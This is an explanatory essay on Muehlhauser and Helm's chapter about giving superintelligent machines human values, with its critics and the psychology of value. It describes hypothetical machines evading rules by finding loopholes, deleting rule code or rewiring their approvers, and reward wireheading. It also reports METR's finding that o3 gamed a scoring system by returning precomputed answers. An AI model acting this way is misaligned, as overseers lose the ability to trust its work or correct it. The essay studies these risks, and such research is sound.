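# Muehlhauser and Helm on complex human values and value extrapolation

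## What do Muehlhauser and Helm argue?

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) is a book chapter about the goals people should give to a machine that could outdo them at nearly everything. They argue that human values are too complicated to write directly into such a machine, and that people know their own values too poorly to try. They recommend instead that the machine pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Working out what that would be is called *value extrapolation*, which draws on philosophical accounts of value known as ideal preference theories.

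When Muehlhauser and Helm wrote, machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, dealt mostly with software and robots already in use. A smaller group of researchers worried about a future AI so powerful that nobody could correct it after the fact. Muehlhauser and Helm asked what would happen if such an AI followed the machine ethicists' proposals literally.

### How the chapter came out

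Muehlhauser and Helm both worked at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which Muehlhauser led as executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, which is why their chapter lists that affiliation despite its 2012 copyright. Singularity University had acquired the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

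The text exists in several versions and under two titles. In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics (Abstract)*, a paragraph from November 2011, Muehlhauser and Helm (2011) already said they would end by recommending ideal preference theories. Muehlhauser then asked readers of the forum LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*. A revised draft is dated 26 February 2012, and a preprint was online by the end of March. The paper also reached some general readers. According to the forum post *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, the magazine's writer linked to the paper while warning of a genie that grants what people ask for instead of what they want.

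Springer published the volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, as an e-book on 3 April 2013 and in hardcover ten days later. The printed chapter kept its first title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". MIRI used a second title, "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics", in its announcement of the book, *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), and on the version it distributes. That version has a note about "minor changes", but the argument is the same in both.

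### From intelligence to optimization

"Singularity" loosely means a technological upheaval that would transform civilisation. The narrower forecast that matters here is an *intelligence explosion*, which the mathematician I. J. Good was the first to describe. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues present it as a runaway cycle in which software minds improve themselves, and each more intelligent generation appears sooner than the one before. If that happened, people might have to decide the machine's goals before the cycle began, because they could no longer redirect the machine afterwards.

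What a machine is after depends on its *goal system*. Muehlhauser and Helm picture this as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, higher numbers for states the machine prefers. In the standard theory, such a machine picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here s stands for each state that might follow action a, P(s | a) is the machine's estimate of how likely that state is, and U(s) is the number the function gives it. Their stock example is a machine whose function counts paperclips. Suppose one plan would yield ten million paperclips for certain, and another has an even chance of yielding thirty million or none. The machine chooses the second plan because its expected yield is fifteen million. Lying to somebody or paving over farmland would affect the choice only by changing the expected number of paperclips.

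Good called a machine smarter than any human "ultraintelligent", and later writers settled on "superintelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm avoid both words because people associate intelligence with other desirable traits. In the surveys they cite, laypeople associate it with being creative, careful and socially competent, and think dishonest or unreliable people lack it. Chinese respondents add modesty and perseverance. Part of the cause may be the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the feeling it arouses. People like intelligence, so they credit intelligent people with other likeable traits. Experts make similar associations. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, and offered as partial evidence that criminality goes down as IQ goes up. But that pattern presumably has its causes in human brains and societies, and those causes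 may not apply to a machine.

The chapter therefore uses the term *machine superoptimizer* instead. A superoptimizer has an enormous amount of optimization power, which is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. It need not be honest, modest, conscious, or open to moral argument. Muehlhauser and Helm grant that even this notion of optimization power is incomplete. They do not adopt AI researcher Shane Legg's formal measure of intelligence, because it scores an agent by the reward it collects and they want a measure that also covers goals about the state of the world.

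The word "superoptimizer" blocks the bad inference from "very intelligent" to "probably good", but it is no evidence that such a machine would probably be bad. The definition implies only that a superoptimizer *could* have any goal. How often capable machines would end up with harmful goals depends on how people build them, not on what they are called. One reader of the draft Muehlhauser posted made a similar complaint, that the passage sounded as if the machine would behave differently under a different name.

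### The argument in six steps

With the terms in place, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that improves itself could become so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from achieving its goals.
2. If those goals differ from human ones, the result could be disastrous for humans and for what they value.
3. People should therefore give the machine goals that match what they want, and do it before the machine outgrows their control.
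4. No moral theory tried so far does this safely, and neither do rules or learning from examples. A machine that enforced one with great power and complete literalness, like the "Golem Genie" of the authors' thought experiment, would make a world people do not want.
5. Cognitive science suggests why. People have poor insight into their own motives, and the brain arrives at values by several processes at once.
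6. Designers should therefore aim at the values people would hold on reflection, which may be simpler and more consistent than the ones they hold now.

The support for these steps is uneven. Muehlhauser and Helm rely mostly on other people's work, and on a chapter Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon for the same book, to support the claims that a self-improving AI could escape control and that this could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. They state both claims as conditionals, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can still read the rest as an answer to what we should do if one happened.

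Muehlhauser and Helm also take largely from the companion chapter the idea that the answer lies in the machine's goals rather than in external restraints. They say this may be "the only lasting solution". They add a short argument of their own that a superoptimizer would treat any outside restraint as another obstacle to remove or get around.

Muehlhauser and Helm test a handful of moral theories and conclude that each one fails. They admit that they cannot show the same for every theory anybody has devised, and they invite readers to test the rest themselves. They do not claim that no moral theory could pass, and their argument shows only that none has so far.

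The last step is the biggest jump. Even if present human values are very hard to specify, it does not follow that reflective values are any easier. The argument also needs reflection to make values simpler or more consistent, which Muehlhauser and Helm suggest only tentatively. They write that extrapolated values "might be simpler" and that extrapolation "may dissolve" the contradictions in a person's preferences. Extrapolation also has to start from the same tangled present values that made direct specification look hopeless. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that it "does not resolve the problem of specifying intractably complex current human values". They hope that neuroscience, which they also use to show how hard the problem is, will help make it tractable. The part of the brain's valuation machinery that deliberates may be more consistent than people's behaviour, and so easier to read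 values from.

### A recommendation, not an attack

The chapter can easily be mistaken for a case against extrapolation because most of it is about the difficulty of the problem. In the institute's version, it doesn't introduce extrapolation until the bottom of page 13, and the main text ends on page 17. One reader of the draft objected that it discussed the problem at length but said very little about what a solution would look like.

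Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish the desires people happen to have now from those they would have after reflection, which explains why they seem to reject a desire theory and then endorse one a few pages later. They conclude that a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of people's current desires might rewire everyone to be perfectly content lying on the ground. Before endorsing a desire theory, they note that a certain class of desire satisfaction theories will turn out to be promising. As an example of the approach they favour, they quote coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected together.

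Muehlhauser and Helm list six advantages of value extrapolation, then raise several questions they cannot answer. Which extrapolation procedure should designers use, and whose values should they feed into it? How can they extract a coherent set of values from a human brain? How far would different people's values converge? Could a computer run the process, and could it do so without causing unacceptable harm? Would the machine keep the resulting values while it rewrote itself, and how much would small errors in the extrapolation matter? A reader may well judge some of these problems fatal, but Muehlhauser and Helm present them as reasons for more research by neuroscientists, philosophers, economists and decision theorists.

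The commentary that Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter is much more hostile. Its writer, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, welcomes the term "superoptimizer" but rejects everything else the chapter says about ethics. Vallverdú argues that ethics has no universal foundation and that each community has its own code, based on different basic concepts. No amount of cleverness will uncover "true values" beneath these codes, in Vallverdú's view, because there are none.

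The objection partly fails as a reply to this chapter. Muehlhauser and Helm don't take a side on whether morality has any objective basis, and they want the machine to find what people would want, which is a question about people. Variation between cultures does suggest that there is no easy answer to how far values would converge, but they already list that question as open.

Vallverdú's other objection is that a being's body, with the emotions that come with it, shapes how it interacts with the world and what it can want, so superoptimizers with bodies and minds unlike ours would have their own ethics. Both sides agree that a machine would not share human values by default, which is the reason to worry about its goals. But if Vallverdú is right about the rest, programmers could not give a machine human values whatever they wrote into its goal system, and the plan would fail before extrapolation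 began. The argument assumes that any rational agent must have emotions. The chapter's superoptimizer need not feel anything, and Vallverdú gives no reason why a system that ranks states of the world by number would have to.

### What the notes set aside

Muehlhauser and Helm set several limits on the chapter's scope in footnotes. For simplicity, they consider only one AI, but they allow that several might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and compete for years or decades, with consequences perhaps even harder to predict. They also leave out AI derived from the human mind, such as whole brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular brain. Such a copy would presumably already have complex human values, so the problem of giving an AI human values would take a different form.

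The most important exclusion today is reinforcement learning, the method in which an agent receives a numerical reward and learns to act so as to get more of it. Muehlhauser and Helm say they do not have in mind the reinforcement learning agents of their day. They describe such an agent's only goal as maximizing expected reward, so it may "wirehead", which means seizing control of its own reward signal. For example, suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward whenever a camera shows a clean floor. If it pursues only reward, it can succeed by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. A robot with a utility function over the state of the floor gains nothing from this, because the floor is still dirty. Muehlhauser and Helm also doubted that reinforcement learners could become superintelligent, since an agent with no model of itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Their doubt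 was a poor guide to which methods would matter, since reinforcement learning is now a standard part of how developers train their most capable models.

Today's language models fit neither description well. Developers train a network to predict text and then adjust it further, often by rewarding some answers over others, rather than writing a utility function into it. Any goals the model ends up with come from that training, but it doesn't necessarily pursue reward for its own sake, as the agents in the footnote do. To apply the chapter's warning about goals that differ from human ones, we have to assume that training produces something that pursues stable goals in the world. The case against moral theories and rules also assumes a machine that follows its specification literally and has no common sense, whereas a language model has learned from human writing what people usually mean. The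 chapter comes closest to present practice in a short passage on machines that learn ethics from examples, where the danger is that the machine learns the wrong principle even though the examples are correct.

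## Why not give the machine a moral theory, rules or examples?

Moral philosophers often attack a theory by finding a case where following it would be absurd or monstrous. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize pleasure, seems to imply that they should plug themselves into a machine that gives them pleasant experiences. A strict duty to keep promises might require someone to drive past a car crash because a friend is waiting for lunch. Defenders repair the theory, and critics find another case. Muehlhauser and Helm call this the "moral theory merry-go-round" and compare it to philosophers' repeated failures to define knowledge. They ask the reader to imagine having to choose a theory anyway.

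### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that an unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles that covers every possible situation. The genie will enforce those principles throughout the universe until the end of time, and nobody will be able to amend them. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its owner tells it. One golem, for example, polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

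Muehlhauser and Helm expect trouble from two of the genie's properties, and they think a machine superoptimizer would have both. *Superpower* is an unprecedented ability to reshape reality, which lets the genie reach its goals by efficient methods that people would not anticipate. *Literalness* means that the genie recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, so it acts in ways that violate common sense. They regard common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans happen to have and an artificial mind might lack.

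The golem with the dish is literal but not superpowerful, and its owner loses only a dish. With superpower, the same sort of mistake would be impossible to undo. But a superpowerful genie that knew what its owner had in mind and acted on it would be much less alarming. The thought experiment therefore depends on literalness at least as much as on power, and most of the later disagreement is about literalness.

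### Pleasure, suffering and desire

Muehlhauser and Helm first test hedonistic utilitarianism, which some philosophers still defend. A programmer would have to define pleasure. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" added to sensations rather than a sensation itself. A pattern of neural activity encodes the sensation, and small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add the gloss. A machine that maximized this gloss in humans could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply it to everything people feel. It could also restructure their brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, received as much gloss as possible.

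If pleasure is defined more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal in a brain or a computer, the machine would not need humans. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can hold.

Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. A hedonist could answer that the dislike is a prejudice and that the world of tiny minds is the best one. The thought experiment can't refute this answer, but it does show that most people would not want a hedonist's theory enforced on them. That is enough for an argument about giving a machine goals that match what people want.

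Muehlhauser and Helm discuss negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimize suffering, in a single sentence. They say the machine would find a painless way to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to suffer.

Satisfying people's desires looks more promising. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants actually happens, not if the person merely believes it has. They still think the machine could probably satisfy desires more fully by rewiring people than by building a utopia for them, because each person's preferences are inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies them all, and because different people's desires conflict. If two people each want to be world chess champion, at least one will be disappointed unless the machine changes their desires. It could easily satisfy both by making them want only to lie on the ground.

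A designer could tell the machine to count only the desires people have today. Rewiring would then score badly, since hardly anyone today wants to lie on the ground for ever. But those desires would still be inconsistent and competing, and the machine would keep serving them long after people had changed their minds. Muehlhauser and Helm instead favour using the desires people would have on reflection.

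### Rules

Isaac Asimov built many of his robot stories on the ways that rules fail. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule, such as never harming a human, gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm add that even complete and consistent rules can cause trouble when a machine applies them one after another.

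It also matters whether the rules are part of the machine's goals. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a superoptimizer to get around rules that are outside its goals. It could look for loopholes, delete the code that contains the rules, or build a second machine without them. To prevent this, the programmers would have to think of every evasion before a much more capable machine did.

If the rules are part of the machine's goals, it has no motive to evade them, but someone must still define their terms, such as "harm" and "human" in "Do not harm humans". Defining harm as pain in the nervous system raises the difficulties with pleasure again.

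The law professor John Danaher, who analysed the chapter in two 2013 essays for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was not much worried by dilemmas. He argued that in a true dilemma no course of action is right or wrong, so nobody can complain about the one the machine takes. The problem of definitions is harder to dismiss because it also arises in ordinary cases.

### Examples, and the tanks that probably never were

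Programmers could instead show the machine many particular cases and let it work out the principles. Muehlhauser and Helm think this unsafe for two reasons. The machine may learn the wrong principle because the cases used to train it and the cases used to test it share a coincidental pattern. A superoptimizer would also create situations so new that no earlier case could prepare it for them.

They illustrate the danger with a story from the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. It did well on its training photographs and on others it had not seen, then failed on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows instead of tanks.

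The tank experiment probably never happened. Jeff Kaufman looked for the source of the Dreyfus version in *Detecting Tanks* and found none. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected decades of retellings that contradict one another. In some, the network sorts American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The accounts also differ on whether the giveaway was the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. Branwen traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, which later retellings seem to have turned into an experimental result. Fredkin agreed that he was the source in an email that appears on the LessWrong page *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled standing up after a talk on detecting tanks and remarking that the picture with tanks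 was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day.

Researchers have since documented this danger properly. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could also identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, which was useful for predicting pneumonia because it was far more common in one system's images than in another's.

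*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to the chapter's worry. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still dodge obstacles well, but it was heading for the wrong place.

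Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the risk from biased data and distracts from the larger risk that AI systems will optimize for the wrong utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from the story that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe". Even if the story were true, it would show only that a particular set of examples was inadequate. Muehlhauser and Helm have also just spent several pages describing explicit goals that end in catastrophe.

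### How much does the argument prove?

Muehlhauser and Helm admit that their survey is partial. They name more than a dozen theories they have no room to examine, including virtue theories, contractarian theories (which base morality on agreement), several refined forms of utilitarianism, and Kant's ethics. They say in a note that they expect Kant's ethics to fail for the same reasons as the rest.

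Danaher tried to state exactly what such a partial survey could support. He set the chapter against a "naive response" to the danger, which has two premises. Programmers could easily give a superintelligent machine the best available moral values or rules, and a machine that had them would not be "unfriendly", meaning that it would not lead to disaster. Danaher chose "best available moral values" over the chapter's phrase "what we want" because plenty of people want violent or self-destructive things. He read the chapter's case against theories and rules as an attack on the second premise. In his reconstruction it runs:

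1. If the best available moral values or rules have disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligent machine that has them is likely to bring about a world that realizes those implications.
2. The best available accounts do have at least one such implication.
3. Therefore a machine with the best available values or rules is still likely to be unfriendly.

The chapter's argument against learning from examples, which Danaher laid out separately, is an objection to the premise that giving a machine good values would be easy. The machine would probably, or at least could easily, learn the wrong values or meet situations very unlike its examples, and the consequences would then be unpredictable and perhaps disastrous.

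Danaher thought a sample of theories was enough to show the weakness of the naive response. He was less sure of the first premise in the list, because it assumes literalness and he did not know enough about programming to say whether that was realistic. He mentioned the critic Alexander Kruel, who thought that people worried about AI risk ignored how programmers work. On that view, developers would stop work on a system that followed its rules in bizarre ways. This fairly describes ordinary software development, but stopping work would protect people only if the bizarre behaviour appeared while the system was still weak enough to switch off.

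Philosophers tend to reject a moral theory if it gives the wrong answer in any possible world, however remote. Danaher also questioned whether a machine's moral theory has to meet that standard, and sketched an argument that it does: a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world.

That argument proves too much, since being able to bring about a world is no reason to do it. But a maximizer aims for whichever reachable world its function scores highest. A universe of tiny blissful minds would be only a thought experiment if nobody could ever create it. If a machine can create it, and no other reachable world scores as high, the machine will try to. So the theory does not need to be right about every possible world, but the reachable world it scores highest must not be a terrible one.

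### Would an intelligent machine be so stupid?

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), Richard Loosemore argued that a family of scenarios in which a machine, told to make people happy, forces everyone onto a dopamine drip is incoherent. He quoted the chapter's definition of literalness and called it a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that the machine treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If nearly every human on Earth protested against its plan, it would have overwhelming evidence of an error. A machine that ignored such evidence would presumably have ignored it on other subjects too, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

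One of the first replies beneath the essay identifies its weak point. Suppose the programmers write a definition of benevolence, B001, and tell the machine to maximize it, but people actually care about something else, B002. The machine may come to understand that its makers would have preferred B002. It has made no mistake about the facts, and B001 contains no instruction to switch. Loosemore's "error" is the programmers' error, and the machine has a reason to correct it only if it already aims at what they intended.

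People are in a similar position with evolution. MIRI observed in a research agenda that humans who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Loosemore proposed building the aim in. Programmers could add code that makes the machine check every plan with them before acting. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it would do that without checking with them first. His reply is correct for the design he described. But somebody still has to define "plan", "asking" and "approval", and a literal machine would exploit a gap in those definitions as readily as one in a definition of harm.

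Loosemore also predicted that the rigid, logic-based systems in these scenarios would never reach general intelligence. He expected more from systems in which huge numbers of weak constraints interact and no single line of code specifies the goal. Neural networks had already moved AI partway in that direction, and today's leading models have much more in common with the design he preferred than with the one he attacked. He also expected such systems to be "inherently stable", which is a separate claim.

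### A formal theory anyway

In *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld cited the chapter as an example of research showing that human values are too complex for simple formulas. He accepted much of the case against such formulas, but thought the need for precision could help people choose among ethical systems. Rule-based ethics depends on distinctions such as the one between killing and letting die, and he doubted that anyone could define these for a machine that did not think in human causal terms. He rejected hedonism because he saw no way to define pleasure for arbitrary minds without appealing to what those minds prefer.

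That leaves preference utilitarianism, which aims to fulfil preferences. The programmer defines what it is for anything to have a preference, rather than listing what people value, and the machine finds out the rest. Oesterheld believed this answers the usual objection that a theory, applied consistently, leads to something nobody wants, because a preference utilitarian machine will not do what nobody wants.

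The reply works only if the definition picks out the right preferences and weighs them sensibly. Oesterheld called the definition the only problem left and attempted one in a companion paper, but the problem is large. He allowed that mice, bacteria and even inanimate objects have preferences, only weaker ones. Because bacteria are so numerous, the result would depend heavily on how the machine adds these preferences up. The definition would also have to specify whether preferences that the machine has created count, or the rewiring problem returns.

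### Language models and the old argument

When Muehlhauser and Helm wrote their chapter, no machine could hold a sensible conversation about right and wrong. Language models now can, and they usually interpret a moral request as its author meant it. They learned to do so largely from examples, the method that Muehlhauser and Helm considered unsafe.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI should become more optimistic as a result. He claimed they had expected it to be difficult to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and separately difficult to make an AI care about maximizing that function. He did not claim they thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

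Barnett thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to solving the first. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a reasonable verdict, in a form that people could inspect and use. He cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. Soares had called the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron.

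Yudkowsky commented on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He wrote that it is straightforward to get something into an AI's predictions but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. The complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well use them, but they were never the obstacle. In 2024 he added a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that it, too, was about what an AI's preferences must contain. Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

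Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked in the same discussion how anyone would use good language understanding to make a superintelligence safe, if it does solve a major part of the problem. One answer was that developers could make a system reason in text that people can read. Bensinger accepted that language models open up some useful research, but he denied that this amounts to solving a major part of alignment. Another reply was that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model's grasp of moral concepts is already inside the system making the decision.

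In the older picture, programmers had to fix the machine's goals before it could understand words like "honest" or "harm". Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current models learn such concepts very early, from the human writing in their training data. Developers can therefore refer to these concepts while they shape the model's behaviour. He adds that a model can know what the words mean without being motivated by them.

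Barnett did not discuss Muehlhauser and Helm, but his argument may count against them more than against Yudkowsky. Their central claim is that human values are "difficult to specify", and their genie fails because it recognizes only precise specifications. They say much less about how a machine might come to care about a correct specification once it had one. Their dismissal of learning from examples now looks too quick, at least as a prediction of how well machines would learn ordinary moral judgment.

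The chapter's argument still counts somewhat against Barnett's standard of "about as good as humans". A function that agrees with ordinary people about ordinary outcomes may still be wrong about the strange outcomes that a powerful maximizer would seek out. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the discussion, granted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that they would still do so under much stronger optimization.

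There is now some direct evidence on the gap between understanding what people want and being motivated to do it. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a faster program, it wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR noted that such models can explain why users don't want this behaviour, and sometimes do it anyway. A golem that polishes away a dish has misunderstood its owner, but misunderstanding doesn't easily explain o3's cheating. A likelier cause is training. Developers reward what a grading program can measure, so a trick that fools the program can earn the same reward as honest work. If so, part of the problem of specification has moved from the goal a programmer writes down to the reward that shapes the model.

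## Do psychology and neuroscience show that human values are complex and inconsistent?

A thought experiment about a genie relies on the reader's intuitions, so Muehlhauser and Helm turn to cognitive science for stronger evidence. They conclude from it that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

This question combines three claims that need different evidence. Values may be *hidden*, so that people can't discover what they want by introspection. They may be *inconsistent*, so that no single ranking of outcomes fits all of a person's choices. Or they may be *complex*, so that even a correct description would be enormously long. One of these can be true without another. A smoker may know that she wants both to smoke and to quit, in which case her values conflict but aren't hidden. A man may care only about status, which is a simple value,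 and never admit it to himself. If values are hidden, a programmer can't learn them by asking people; if they are inconsistent, there may be no utility function to find; and if they are complex, the function may be too long to write down.

### Swapped photographs and swapped opinions

The main evidence that values are hidden comes from an experiment that used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a concealed second card to hand them the rejected face instead.

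Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Even counting every suspicion they voiced afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

Muehlhauser and Helm get the gist right but some details wrong. They describe the participants as male, but 70 of the 120 were women. They also give "I like her smile" as a reason invented by someone who had really chosen a solemn-faced woman. In the paper's discussion, the participant who cites a smile is holding the solemn woman's photograph. Johansson and colleagues count this as a truthful report, since it can only be about the woman originally chosen. Their example of an invented reason is praising dark hair after picking the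 blonde.

The chapter's summary, "Very few subjects noticed", also describes individual trials more accurately than it describes people. In an earlier computer version with five swaps per participant, participants caught about a third of the swaps, but 13 of the 22 caught at least one.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice that were not their actual reasons, but not that they were wrong about which face they preferred when they pointed to it. Choosing between strangers' faces also matters little to people, and the participants had no reason to suspect a trick. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

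Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) came closer to testing values in a later experiment, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements, then used a glued paper slip to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to do so. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of the participants accepted at least one, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had said. People with strong opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but nearly a third of reversals still went unnoticed when the person had marked the very end of the scale.

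People seem to keep some trace of their original opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about swapped answers even when they hadn't noticed the swap. Unlike participants in Swedish research, they also didn't change their voting intentions. Detection rates also depend on when they are measured. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents' detection rate was about 10% at the time of the swap but over half when the researchers asked afterwards.

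Asking people what they value could also create some of the preferences it is meant to discover. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may come to like an option more after being misled into thinking they chose it.

Muehlhauser and Helm's other example is a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere produced this answer, although it had not received the command. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere. The case shows that a person can invent a motive without knowing it, but the face experiments are better evidence of how often this happens in people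 with intact brains.

### Smells, soap and moral judgment

Muehlhauser and Helm say that irrelevant circumstances affect moral judgment more than people realise. Their examples include freshly baked bread, a faint smell of fart spray, and feeling clean.

For their claim about bread, Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 1994 paper by Robert Baron and Jill Thomley on pleasant fragrances. The outcomes named in its title are "Task Performance and Helping", not moral judgment. A study Baron published in 1997 fits the claim better, since it found that shoppers near bakeries and coffee shops were more willing to help a stranger. But even that would show an effect on kindness, not on what people think is right.

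The other two citations are relevant. Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) ran four experiments in which they induced disgust with a bad smell, a filthy room, a memory or a film clip. Disgusted participants judged moral offences more severely, although in three of the experiments the effect depended on how attentive they were to their bodily sensations. Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues (2010) found that people who had cleaned their hands, or imagined themselves clean, judged social issues more harshly. But another 2008 paper by Schnall's group had reported that cleanliness made judgments milder.

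These findings have not held up well. David Johnson and colleagues could not reproduce the milder judgments in 2014, and in 2016 they found no effect when they repeated the memory experiment with a far larger sample. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments. On average, disgust made judgments only 0.11 standard deviations harsher, and the estimate fell to −0.01 after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells, but Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) reported no effect on moral judgment when eleven laboratories repeated a prominent experiment with a bitter drink.

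A newer analysis found a larger effect, but Landy and Goodwin's lower estimate is more credible, at least for disgust unrelated to the offence, because they searched for unpublished experiments. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, put the effect at 0.40 across 101 studies, all of them peer-reviewed. They found little sign of publication bias, but their results varied enormously from study to study. Forty of the studies measured how easily disgusted people are in general, and such people may judge harshly for other reasons. The effect was 0.30 for disgust that researchers induced, 0.41 for sights, smells and other sensory stimuli, and 0.00 for cleansing.

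Muehlhauser and Helm also say that rule-based moral thinking may mostly be rationalization of emotional reactions. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* gives a reason to doubt this: researchers have relied heavily on disgusting scenarios, where people find their reactions unusually hard to justify. In one study of harmful acts, only one of the three principles tested left most participants unable to explain their judgments, so people evidently know some of their moral reasons.

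### Choices that no utility function fits

The case for inconsistency is much stronger. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the economist Maurice Allais without explaining his example, which takes only two choices. In the first, a person can have:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing

In the second, the options are:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
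- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and then D. Let U(1) and U(5) be the utilities of one and five million dollars, and set the utility of nothing at zero, which is allowed because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Preferring A to B means:

U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.89 × U(1), so 0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5)

Preferring D to C means:

0.10 × U(5) > 0.11 × U(1)

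The two cannot both be true, whatever numbers we pick. A machine that assumed these people were maximizing expected utility over money would find no utility function that fits.

The choices can be consistent if we describe the outcomes more finely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than losing a long shot, because of the regret, so we could treat the two as different outcomes. But if we can split outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any behaviour consistent.

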